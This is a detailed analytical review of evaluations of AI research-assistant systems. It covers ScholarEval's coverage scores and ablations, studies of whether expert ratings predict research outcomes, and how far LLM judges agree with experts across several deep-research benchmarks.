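| ScholarEval (GPT-4.1) | 2.72 | 43% |
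| DR Tulu | 2.33 | 33% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 2.28 | 32% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet alone | 2.18 | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 2.18 | 30% |
| ScholarEval (GPT-5.1 Instant) | 2.17 | 29% |
| ScholarEval (Llama 3.3) | 2.04 | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant alone | 1.94 | 24% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 1.90 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 alone | 1.83 | 21% |

Moussa and colleagues report that ScholarEval improves on OpenAI Deep Research by more than 20% in relative terms. The lead is about 38% when measured from the lowest possible score rather than from zero. The same correction makes the absolute scores look worse, since even the best system got less than halfway from missing every point to making every point clearly.

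ScholarEval's lead doesn't depend on having a better language model. On the AI ideas, ScholarEval running on o4-mini scored 2.78, while OpenAI's own system built on o4-mini scored 2.35. With GPT-5.1 Instant or Llama 3.3, however, ScholarEval scored higher than the model alone but lower than both deep-research systems.

Splitting the points by label shows where the coverage comes from:

| Rubric points | ScholarEval (Claude) | OpenAI Deep Research |
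|---|---|---|
| Strengths | 3.65 | 2.98 |
| Weaknesses | 2.56 | 2.12 |
| Soundness | 2.61 | 2.17 |
| Contribution | 3.24 | 2.60 |
| Major | 2.93 | 2.41 |
| Minor | 2.51 | 2.08 |

Both systems match reviewers' praise much more often than their criticism, probably because praise is more predictable. Judging from the averages, about four in five points are weaknesses, which are what a researcher most needs to hear before starting. ScholarEval scores 2.56 on weaknesses, about halfway between the score for raising a related matter and the score for making part of the reviewer's point.

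The higher scores on contribution are a little surprising, because *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews focus on technical validity and neglect novelty. ScholarEval writes a separate contribution review, and Moussa and colleagues asked the other systems to do the same, which may correct this imbalance.

The statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are. They treat all 1,076 points as independent, although each idea contributes about nine points, which the grader checks against the same review. This matters little for the overall lead of 0.44 over DR Tulu, but more in neuroscience, where the lead is 0.24 and there are only 33 ideas. In ecology, the GPT-4.1 version of ScholarEval did not significantly beat either deep-research system, although the main text describes its gains as significant in every discipline.

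### What each part of the system adds

Moussa and colleagues removed one part of ScholarEval at a time and tested the rest on the AI ideas, with Claude as the language model:

| Version | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2.91 |
| Soundness review based on search snippets, without the papers' methods and results | 2.47 |
| No recommended papers or papers from bibliographies | 2.42 |
| No pairwise comparisons | 2.39 |
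| Claude alone | 2.28 |

Removing any one part cut the gain over Claude alone by at least 70%. Moussa and colleagues conclude that every part supplies essential context.

The finding about methods and results fits other evidence. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas would work better and gave it papers to help. Its accuracy was 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers.

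The other two results are harder to explain. Both removed parts belong to the contribution review, and only about a quarter of all rubric points concern contribution. If that share also holds for the AI ideas, the contribution score would have to fall by about 2, from 3.34 to roughly 1.4, to lower overall coverage by 0.49. Even without searching, Claude scored 2.57 on those points. Perhaps the contribution review also helped with many soundness points, or the scores vary from run to run. Repeating the tests and reporting the two kinds of points separately would show which explanation is right.

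### What coverage cannot measure

Coverage is a form of recall. It measures how many of the reviewers' points a system made and doesn't count any other points the system made. A review with 40 criticisms, five of which match the rubric, scores the same as a review with only those five, whether the other 35 are perceptive, trivial or wrong.

ScholarEval flagged the central subtraction in the braille study as possibly mathematically invalid. But eLife rated the paper's evidence "convincing", a grade it reserves for appropriate and validated methods, and one of the paper's reviewers called it "a very well-designed study". ScholarEval's coverage score would be the same whether it had identified a problem that eLife's experts missed or raised a textbook objection that makes no practical difference here.

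Counting every unmatched criticism as an error would be just as misleading, because reviewers overlook things. A better test would have experts judge a sample of the unmatched criticisms and report what share are correct and worth acting on.

The prompts may also have favored ScholarEval. Its contribution prompt calls for exhaustive coverage of weaknesses, whereas the prompt for the other systems calls for the biggest strengths and weaknesses. Exhaustive coverage helps on a measure that doesn't penalize extra criticisms. The limits on search dates probably worked against ScholarEval. A filter kept it from finding anything published after the source paper, while the deep-research systems were only instructed not to use later work, so they could occasionally have found the paper itself.

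The original reviewers also had the benefit of hindsight because they had read the finished papers. Disappointing results may have led them to a design flaw that they would never have noticed in a plan. The experts removed remarks about results, but they could not undo the influence of those results on the reviewers' other criticisms. The score of a specialist who had read only the plan would therefore be a fairer target than 5.00, but Moussa and colleagues do not report one.

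### Whether people prefer ScholarEval's reviews

Moussa and colleagues also had an LLM judge compare whole reviews. It chose the better one for evidence, for actionability (how clear and useful the suggestions are) and for depth. These are the win rates of ScholarEval with Claude:

| Criterion | Against OpenAI Deep Research | Against DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 76.6% | 64.0% |
| Actionability | 71.2% | 62.2% |
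| Depth | 83.8% | 66.7% |

The judge was Claude 4 Sonnet, the same model that wrote ScholarEval's reviews, so part of the lead could be a preference for its own style. Six doctoral students compared a small sample of ScholarEval and OpenAI reviews under the same instructions, and preferred ScholarEval's in 71% of cases for evidence, 82% for actionability and 79% for depth. Their ratings suggest that the judge's preference for its own style doesn't explain the whole lead.

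People and models could still make the same grading mistake. The depth criterion rewards specific details about the cited work, and exact percentages look like depth even when the cited paper doesn't contain them.

A blinded user study gives better evidence about usefulness. Eighteen researchers, all doctoral students or more senior, submitted 46 of their own ideas. Either ScholarEval or OpenAI Deep Research reviewed each idea, and the researchers then scored the reviews. They could not reliably guess which system had written a review.

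| Measure | ScholarEval | OpenAI Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| References that were new to the expert and worth using | 2.66 | 1.09 |
| Methods or dimensions that matched the expert's intention | 3.88 | 2.91 |
| Usefulness (out of 10) | 7.80 | 6.56 |
| Focus on the most important points (out of 10) | 7.48 | 6.46 |
| Engagement with the literature (out of 10) | 7.62 | 6.41 |
| Value of the suggestions (out of 10) | 7.31 | 6.12 |

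All six differences are statistically significant after adjusting for some experts giving higher marks than others. The study partly addresses both main objections, because the model that wrote the reviews played no part in scoring them, and the experts rated everything in a review, including criticisms that no rubric would contain. The experts also knew their own plans better than any outside judge could.

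But experts can find a criticism useful without checking that it is correct. After an hour spent writing an idea, reading the review and filling in the form, they would have had little time to open the cited papers. The two systems also reviewed different ideas, so with only 46 evaluations some of the gap could come from the ideas themselves. The first two measures in the table are counts, which favour a system that lists more. The participants were keen users of AI, rating their own use of it for research at 7.2 out of 10, which Moussa and colleagues think may have raised both systems' scores.

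### Methods without a precedent

A review based on the literature has difficulty judging a method that nobody has tried. ScholarEval may find no support for it and many problems with the most similar methods. Moussa and colleagues acknowledge that the system could misjudge such a method, but reply that the vast majority of ideas have some precedent.

That is a fair defence of the system for everyday use, because most plans combine known methods and a researcher gains a lot from learning that one of them failed in a similar setting. It is weaker if a funder or an automated laboratory uses the reviews to decide which ideas to pursue. The rare ideas without precedent may include the most valuable ones, so rejecting them could do harm out of proportion to their number.

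The verdicts on soundness and originality can also conflict, because a close precedent makes a method look sounder and the idea look less original. ScholarEval avoids some of this conflict by keeping the verdicts separate. It would be even more helpful if its soundness review distinguished "similar methods failed" from "no similar method found", because the first is a reason to change the plan and the second may only be a reason to run a small pilot.

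### Whether ratings before an experiment predict its results

ScholarIdeas tests agreement with reviewers, so its value partly depends on whether experts can tell good ideas from bad ones. Two linked studies of research on language models suggest that experts often can't.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had experts rate ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The experts rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the human ones. The comparison was not quite even, because each person supplied one idea, while the model's came from extensive sampling. Choosing among many written candidates may favour ideas that read well.

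In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had people carry the ideas out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea, either from a person (19 ideas) or from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24 ideas). The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

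| Rating (out of 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every rating before the experiments, but lower on every rating afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The difference between the two groups after the experiments is significant for most ratings if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but for none if each idea counts once. Counting each idea once is safer because each paper had four or five reviewers. The study therefore shows that the model's apparent advantage disappeared, but not that its ideas were worse.

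Reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, many wrote that an idea would be exciting if it worked. Afterwards they could see whether it had, and they noticed missing baselines, weak metrics and high costs that hardly anyone had mentioned before. Some of the model's plans relied on paying native speakers or experts to rate outputs. The researchers replaced this with automatic scoring in six cases, and leaving those six out did not change the result.

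A soundness review might have caught some of these faults earlier. One of the model's ideas proposed using two datasets that lacked the speaker information the experiment needed, and a reviewer could have found this out by reading about the datasets. But nobody could have learned from the literature whether a new prompting technique would beat a simple one.

Ratings before and after the experiments were almost unrelated. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among the model's ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. With so few ideas, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3 for the model's ideas and from −0.3 to 0.6 for the human ones, so experts may still have some foresight. All the ideas concerned prompting techniques, and the model dates from 2024, so ratings of newer models' ideas may not drop by the same amount. The model's age has less to do with the difficulty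 experts had in judging untested ideas.

Novelty seems a poor guide to performance. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe MLRC-Bench, in which AI agents propose and implement methods for seven machine-learning research competitions. The correlation between a method's novelty rating and its measured effectiveness was −0.06. They add that the novelty ratings could still be right, since a new method can easily fail.

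Wen and colleagues tested whether experts and a language model could predict which of two published ideas for the same problem did better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 pairs, the majority vote of five specialists was right 22 times (48.9%). A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and able to search for papers was right 29 times (64.4%). Its accuracy was 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on comparisons among 35 unpublished ideas from the execution study.

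Models without this training scored about 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. However, a model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly with the two ideas in both orders. Guessing independently each time would achieve that on only a quarter of the pairs, so these models may have had some skill. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to smaller models, with 11,488 pairs of ideas.

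These predictors have passed a test that hasn't been tried on ScholarEval, but they only pick the idea with the higher benchmark scores and don't explain how to improve the other one. Si and colleagues released the 43 ideas with the later reviews, so researchers could test ScholarEval in a similar way. They could run it on the original plans and count how many of the faults that emerged after 100 hours of work also appear in its 12-minute reviews.

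## How far automatic judges agree with experts

An LLM judge's measured agreement with experts depends heavily on what the experts compare, how researchers count ties and how many reports they use.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose an expert and a judge each check a report for ten rubric points. The expert finds six, and the judge finds five, four of which the expert also found. Both mark three points as missing, so their percentage agreement is 70% (seven of ten points).

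F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's "yes" verdicts that the expert shares (4/5), with recall, the share of the expert's "yes" verdicts that the judge also gives (4/6):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.73

A judge that answered "yes" every time would have a precision of 6/10, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75. Its F1 would be higher than the real judge's, even though it would not have read the report. Cohen's kappa avoids this problem by correcting for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0.40 for the real judge and 0 for the one that always answers "yes".

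Kendall's tau, the same rank correlation as in the DRBench Pro test, is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A variant called tau-b also adjusts for ties. These are the rankings of six systems from the Allen Institute for AI's March 2026 study of ScholarQA-CS2, by Hwang and colleagues:

| System | Experts' rank | Judge's rank |
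|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA (Allen Institute) | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA-SFT (a small fine-tuned model) | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

The rankings agree on 11 of the 15 pairs and disagree on 4, so tau is 7/15, or 0.47. Three of the four disagreements involve Elicit, a commercial research assistant, and without it tau is 0.80. The published figures are slightly lower, at 0.40 and 0.70, perhaps because they average over two sets of questions.

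A judge can agree with experts much more often about which system is better than about which single report is better, because random errors cancel out over many questions. Suppose a judge rates the better system's report higher on 60% of questions. Over 100 questions, it has about a 97% chance of rating that system's report higher more than half the time. But if a judge consistently overrates one system, as may have happened with Elicit, adding questions only makes the wrong ranking more stable.

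### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, through the freelance marketplace Upwork. The experts compared three reports at a time, which gave three pairwise comparisons, and could declare ties.

| Setting | Questions | Task | Pairs of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 200 existing questions, with two experts on each | Rank the reports by overall preference | 600 |
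| Near-expert | 20 existing questions that experts chose as within or near their field | Grade the four metrics, then rank the reports | 60 |
| Deep-expert | 25 questions that experts wrote on topics they knew intimately | Grade the four metrics, then rank the reports | 75 |

The judge's numerical scores rarely tie, so the researchers counted close scores as ties. They chose a threshold at which the judge had about as many ties as the experts did.

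With random assignment, two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, and the judge matched the experts on 51.6%. Tau-b was 0.40 for whole systems and 0.25 for individual reports. On pairs where the experts agreed, the judge matched them 62.4% of the time, and tau-b rose to 0.60 for systems and 0.36 for reports.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. That is true, but it is a low standard, and the judge could meet it while making quite different mistakes from the experts. It is more worrying that the judge matched only 62.4% of the verdicts on which both experts agreed. A third expert might also have disagreed with many of those verdicts, but this can't be tested because only two experts ranked each set of reports.

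Ties account for much of the disagreement. The 55.0% agreement rate counts a pair as a disagreement if one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit for such cases would raise agreement to 82.9%. This can't be right as described, because even half credit for the entire remaining 45% would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit could produce 82.9%, which would mean that the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

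*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) found a similar pattern when people compared research ideas. Two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time but contradicted each other only 10% of the time. *SciArena* (2025) leaves ties out of the 2,000 expert votes it uses to test judges, so its agreement rates aren't comparable with rates that include ties.

Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When Hwang and colleagues compared only the two best systems, which were close in quality, the judge matched the experts on 43.4% of pairs, and the experts' agreement with each other was 55.3%. For the best and worst systems, the figures were 83.7% and 73.1%. The higher rate listed for DeepResearch Bench, 71.3% on four systems, is therefore weak evidence that its judge is better.

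Leaving out Elicit raised the judge's agreement with experts from 51.6% to 58.9%. It also raised the system-level correlation from 0.40 to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where experts agreed. Hwang and colleagues had converted every report to the same format, and suspect that this made Elicit's reports worse to read. If so, excluding them is reasonable. But if Elicit's own writing was unclear, the experts noticed a real fault that ScholarQA-CS2 doesn't measure, and 0.40 is the fairer figure.

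### Agreement on single metrics

An expert may prefer a report for reasons unrelated to a particular metric. In the near-expert and deep-expert settings, Hwang and colleagues could compare each of the judge's scores with the expert's overall preference and with the expert's own grade for that metric:

| Judge's score | Near-expert: overall preference | Near-expert: same metric | Deep-expert: overall preference | Deep-expert: same metric |
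|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall (rubric coverage) | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

Agreement between the judge's rubric-coverage scores and the experts more than doubled when the experts graded coverage itself instead of which report they liked. The judge's coverage score therefore predicts people's preferences poorly, but it predicts much better which report they think is more complete.

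Citation precision hardly changed, perhaps because the experts chose which claims to check and often picked different ones than the judge did. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also checked. Their verdicts matched the judge's in 69% of cases when the question was whether a claim had full support, and in 75% when it was whether a single citation backed its claim. Without Elicit's claims, which many of the researchers found confusing, agreement rose to 75% and 81%.

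When the researchers and the judge disagreed about whether a claim was fully supported, the judge was more lenient in 85% of cases. Combined with the 69% agreement, this implies that the judge's pass rate was about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers'. ScholarQA-CS2's citation recall is probably too high by a similar amount, though its ranking of systems could still be right if the judge is equally lenient towards all of them.

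### Near-experts and deep experts

In the near-expert setting, the judge's overall score matched experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs, with a report-level tau-b of 0.50. In the deep-expert setting, it matched on 57.3% of pairs, with a tau-b of 0.25. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but can't reproduce the judgment of someone who knows the topic deeply.

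This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With 60 and 75 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points, so a gap of 7.7 points could easily be chance. Replacing Elicit with Falcon in the deep-expert setting can't explain the gap, because that change should, if anything, have raised agreement. The exception is answer relevance, where the judge agreed more with deep experts than with near-experts.

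A second follow-up gives somewhat better evidence that expertise matters. The researchers showed experts 151 passages where the expert and the judge had disagreed about relevance, along with the judge's reasoning where available. Near-experts and deep experts each kept their original answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts more often switched to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

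Showing people the judge's reasoning may also persuade them to accept its scores. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators reviewed a judge's scores and explanations for ten DeepResearch Bench reports and called 97.5% of them "reasonable". The annotators might still have scored the reports differently on their own, since someone who would have given a report 5 out of 10 may accept a plausible argument for 7.

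### The checks behind ResearcherBench and DeepScholar-Bench

Xu and colleagues compared five candidate rubric judges for ResearcherBench with computer scientists, who graded the same ten reports using the same rubrics. The reports came from different questions and systems. With rubric points weighted, o3-mini had a precision of 0.85, recall of 0.76, F1 of 0.80 and accuracy of 0.76. The other four candidates had F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.81. Xu and colleagues chose o3-mini partly because it was the cheapest, at $0.13 per evaluation.

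These four figures imply that the experts marked about 64% of the weighted points as met. A judge that always answered "yes" would therefore have had an F1 of about 0.78, almost as high as o3-mini's, but an accuracy of only 64%. o3-mini is clearly better than such a judge, but most of the difference does not show in F1.

Xu and colleagues call an F1 of 0.80 "high agreement", citing Landis and Koch's scale, but that scale is for kappa. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses it correctly when it describes a kappa of 0.71 as "substantial". The kappa for o3-mini works out at about 0.50, which is "moderate" on that scale. The judge also credited fewer points than the experts did, about 57% of the weighted total, so ResearcherBench's coverage scores may be several percentage points too low.

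Ten reports are too few to show whether the judge treats seven systems equally, since they average only one or two per system. The check also covered only the rubric, not the citation scores, for which Xu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because it handles long texts well.

For DeepScholar-Bench, Patel and colleagues collected more than 300 labels from 11 doctoral students and compared the majority vote with the automatic judge's labels. Agreement was 71.4% for organisation, 83.3% for the importance of nuggets and 65.9% for the importance of references.

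The samples for organisation and nuggets were probably very small. The organisation percentages are all multiples of one seventh and the nugget percentages are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that the judge agreed with the students on 5 of 7 pairs of sections and 10 of 12 nuggets. If all 11 students labelled every item, they produced 209 labels, which fits the reported total when added to the 130 or so for references. Having many labels per item makes each majority vote more reliable, but agreement on so few items is weak evidence of how the judge would do on others. With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval for agreement is roughly 29% to 96% for organisation and 52% to 98% for nuggets.

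The judge and the students disagreed on organisation twice, and both times the judge gave a tie where the students had a preference. The result for the reference labels is weaker, although the sample is larger. Given how often the students and the judge each chose "important", chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.32.

The 83.3% figure is also less relevant than it looks, because it measures how well the judge tells vital nuggets from merely acceptable ones, and the published nugget score weights both equally. A better test is whether the judge correctly decides that a section contains a nugget. Patel and colleagues report 70% agreement on that in a second check, which used more than 400 labels. The same check found 78% agreement on organisation, 72% on nugget importance and 80% on whether a source supports a claim.

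### When judges agree with each other

Patel and colleagues also compared the system scores of three judges: GPT-4o, Llama 4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Each pair of judges scored the same five systems:

| Metric | GPT-4o and Llama 4 | GPT-4o and DeepSeek | DeepSeek and Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.991 |
| Nugget coverage | 0.413 | 0.920 | 0.668 |
| Relevance rate | 0.941 | 0.980 | 0.942 |
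| Reference coverage | 0.975 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| Citation precision | 0.817 | 0.843 | 0.986 |
| Claim coverage | 0.958 | 0.996 | 0.963 |

Most of these correlations are very high, but the five systems differ greatly in quality, so any competent judge should rank them similarly. Nugget coverage depends most on the choice of judge. GPT-4.1, which graded nuggets for the main results, isn't among the three judges.

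Hwang and colleagues found similar stability when they reran ScholarQA-CS2 with six judge configurations from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The judges' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, while their agreement with the experts stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%. Replacing one judge with another therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement with experts, and agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right.

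LLM judges can agree with each other because they share a bias. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 105 researchers compare anonymous drafts of literature reviews on topics they knew. The researchers preferred the human draft in 77% of decisive comparisons with machine drafts. An LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten sources. On overall usefulness, it agreed with the experts 60.6% of the time and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, 74.7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that both models favor fluent, polished text. That bias would also be a reason to distrust comparisons like ScholarEval's, where the judge was the model that had written some of the reviews.

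Stronger judges agree more closely with experts. In the same study, the rank correlation with experts on overall usefulness was 0.467 for Qwen3-235B, 0.770 for GPT-5.4 and 0.809 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers added examples of expert verdicts to the prompt, the three correlations rose to 0.792, 0.952 and 0.976. The examples came from the same ten sources of drafts, so part of the gain may not carry over to new systems. Instructions can help too. Han and colleagues raised their judge's agreement with experts on pairs of reports from 68% to 84% by adding scoring dimensions, detailed rubrics and expert guidance.

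*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) reports the highest agreement. GPT-5.5 matched human preferences on 84% of 80 pairs of reports when it read both and chose one, and on 86% with a more elaborate procedure. The grading methods of the benchmarks that supplied the tasks, including DeepResearch Bench and ResearchRubrics, matched those preferences on only 64%, perhaps partly because some of them used an older judge.

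All 80 preferences came from one reviewer on the project team, so the results measure how well GPT-5.5 predicts that person's choices. The elaborate procedure agreed with the reviewer in 69 of the 73 pairs where the reviewer picked a winner, but it missed all seven ties.

A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. They agreed with each other 58% of the time and with the judge 68% of the time. Suppose each expert independently picks the majority's favourite 70% of the time. Two experts then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with each expert 70% of the time. So a judge that agrees with experts only as often as they agree with each other, as in the ScholarQA-CS2 study, could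 still improve.

### Noise or different tastes

Experts may disagree because of noise, such as carelessness or fatigue, or because they want different things. Averaging ratings from more graders would cancel out the noise, and Huang and colleagues took this approach for DRBench Pro by averaging three experts' ratings. But if researchers want different things, the average may not reflect what any of them wants.

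Hwang and colleagues favour the second explanation. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own grades for relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to citation recall and relevance. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) similarly argues that experts judging business proposals may apply different but reasonable standards. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) adds that apparent noise can prove systematic once researchers model each judge's habits.

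ScholarQA-CS2 suggests that experts have different priorities, but each expert graded at most ten questions this way, so some of the differences could be chance. A more direct test would have the same experts rank the same reports again a month later. If an expert repeated 90% of their own verdicts but matched colleagues on only 55%, the disagreement would reflect a stable preference, whereas if they repeated only 55%, their verdicts would be mostly noise.

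Zhao and colleagues' experts agreed 86.1% of the time on which draft was more useful overall, but only 55.6% of the time on which had better support for its claims. This is partial evidence against taste as the main cause of disagreement, since usefulness is the more subjective question and should then have produced more disagreement. The published rates are all consistent with a sample of only 36 comparisons, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

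Checking sources is slow, and experts who skip some will disagree for reasons unrelated to taste. This fits DeepFact's finding that specialists judged only 60.8% of its hidden test claims correctly, and Wu and colleagues' finding that the judge and the reviewer agreed least on evidence, at 58.75%. For research ideas, *InsightPro* (2026) reports that soundness was the hardest quality for both experts and judges to agree on. Low agreement about evidence is therefore more likely to include mistakes than low agreement on an overall ranking, which may reflect real differences in what researchers want.

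### What Hwang and colleagues recommend

Their first recommendation is to use overall preferences only to test whether a benchmark ranks systems correctly. To test a particular metric, experts should grade it under the same instructions as the judge. The large gain for rubric coverage supports this, and so does the higher agreement on citations once people and the judge checked the same claims.

Hwang and colleagues also ask benchmark makers to report who the annotators were, which systems they compared and where they disagreed with the judge. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether 80% agreement means the judge is good or the systems were easy to tell apart. Benchmark makers should also report the number of separate items as well as the number of labels.

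The third recommendation is to match the annotators to the test's purpose. Specialists should write and grade their own questions if a metric requires deep knowledge, while near-experts may be a better standard if the judge is meant to represent ordinary users. This is sensible, although the measured difference between the two groups is uncertain. Confirming a gap of 7.7 points would take roughly 600 pairs in each setting, or about 620 hours of expert time and $19,000 at the study's rates of 90 minutes for three pairs and $31 an hour.

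## Where the scores disagree, and why

Even with a perfect judge, a system could score well on one measure and badly on another. Sometimes the difference reflects the system's abilities, since a system that writes well may cite badly. In other cases it comes from the test conditions or the averaging rule. The final score alone doesn't show which of these caused the difference.

### Metrics within one benchmark

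Xie and colleagues compared the RWGBench metrics across 52 combinations of model, prompting method and source of papers. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two metrics rank the combinations in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when they are in reverse order.

| Pair of metrics | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Citation recall and soft recall | 0.89 |
| Structure similarity and judged writing quality | 0.88 |
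| Claim support and judged writing quality | 0.53 |
| Citation recall and citation-frame alignment | 0.16 |
| Citation recall and judged writing quality | 0.02 |
| Citation recall and claim support | −0.13 |

Xie and colleagues take the low correlations as evidence that choosing papers, supporting claims and writing well are separate abilities. But the 52 combinations involve only four models, and recall depended mostly on what the researchers supplied. Recall ranged from 0.278 to 0.971 in the 16 combinations where the model received the authors' own references, never exceeded 0.178 with a search tool, and was necessarily zero in the four combinations without any papers. A correlation near zero therefore mainly shows that giving a model the right references does little to improve its writing.

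But mixing these conditions doesn't seem to have hidden a strong relationship. Among the 16 combinations with the authors' references, recall correlates at 0.20 with writing quality and −0.14 with claim support, close to the figures for all 52.

The trade-off between recall and claim support is clearer within a single model. With dense retrieval, GPT-5.5 recovered about 18% of the authors' references with an ordinary prompt or a multi-stage workflow, but its claim-support score stayed below 0.56. The ALCE-style and target-aware prompts recovered only 9% to 11%, but raised claim support to between 0.64 and 0.69. Stricter instructions probably lead the model to leave out papers it can write little about, which raises claim support but lowers recall.

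Because structure similarity and writing quality correlate at 0.88, averaging them into one score would count nearly the same thing twice.

For ResearcherBench, Xu and colleagues report that citation coverage and research quality "show little correlation", but then describe an "inverse relationship" between them. As evidence they compare OpenAI Deep Research, which has the best rubric coverage and low citation coverage, with Sonar Reasoning Pro, which has the best citation coverage and mediocre rubric coverage. The full set of seven systems looks different:

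| System | Rank on rubric coverage | Rank on citation coverage | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 3 DeeperSearch | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 7 | 4 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 36, so Spearman's correlation is:

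1 − 6 × 36 ÷ (7 × (7² − 1)) = 0.36

The correlation across the seven systems is weakly positive (0.36), not inverse. It stays positive when any one system is left out, ranging from 0.14 without either Grok product to 0.66 without OpenAI. But a correlation that size would need about 30 systems to be statistically significant, so seven are too few to establish even a positive relationship, and "little correlation" is the better description.

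Xu and colleagues suggest that valuable insights on frontier questions often come from reasoning that no single source contains. That could be true, but averages for seven systems aren't enough to test it. A better test would compare the benchmark's 455 reports question by question to see whether those with fewer citations satisfied more of the rubric.

In DeepResearch Bench, systems with higher report scores tend to provide more supported statements, but not a higher proportion of them. Across the 16 systems that Du and colleagues tested, the overall report score has a rank correlation of 0.64 with the number of effective citations and −0.29 with citation accuracy. Both figures are rough because several of the 16 systems are versions of the same model.

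The four parts of that report score hardly disagree. Comprehensiveness has a rank correlation of 0.98 with depth and 0.81 with readability. Du and colleagues describe the parts as "somewhat decoupled" because OpenAI beat Gemini on instruction-following while losing on the others, but OpenAI led by only 49.27 to 49.18. One judge marks all four parts, so a good overall impression of a report may raise every mark.

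### One system in three benchmarks

OpenAI Deep Research has three very different scores for citation support:

| | ResearcherBench | DeepResearch Bench | DeepScholar-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation support | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.399 |
| Version | Product, March–April 2025 | Product, by June 2025 | o3-deep-research through the API, 2025 |
| Search | Open web | Open web | arXiv only |
| Unit | Claim with a link | Statement paired with a link | Inline citation |
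| Requirement | Full or partial support | Sufficient evidence for the statement | Support for at least one claim in the sentence |
| Text the judge reads | Web page | Web page | Snippets from the search |
| Task | Questions about AI research | Reports in 22 fields | Related-work sections |

The gap between 0.84 and 0.78 is ordinary. Five other systems appear in both ResearcherBench and DeepResearch Bench, and four of them also have citation scores within about 5 points of each other:

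| System | Rubric coverage (ResearcherBench) | Report score (DeepResearch Bench) | Citation support (ResearcherBench) | Citation accuracy (DeepResearch Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 70.3% | 47.0 | 84% | 78.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 69.3% | 48.9 | 86% | 81.4% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 48.0% | 42.3 | 85% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 46.6% | 40.2 | 62% | 39.4% |
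| Grok DeeperSearch | 44.0% | 40.2 | 80% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 35.8% | 35.1 | 86% | 88.4% |

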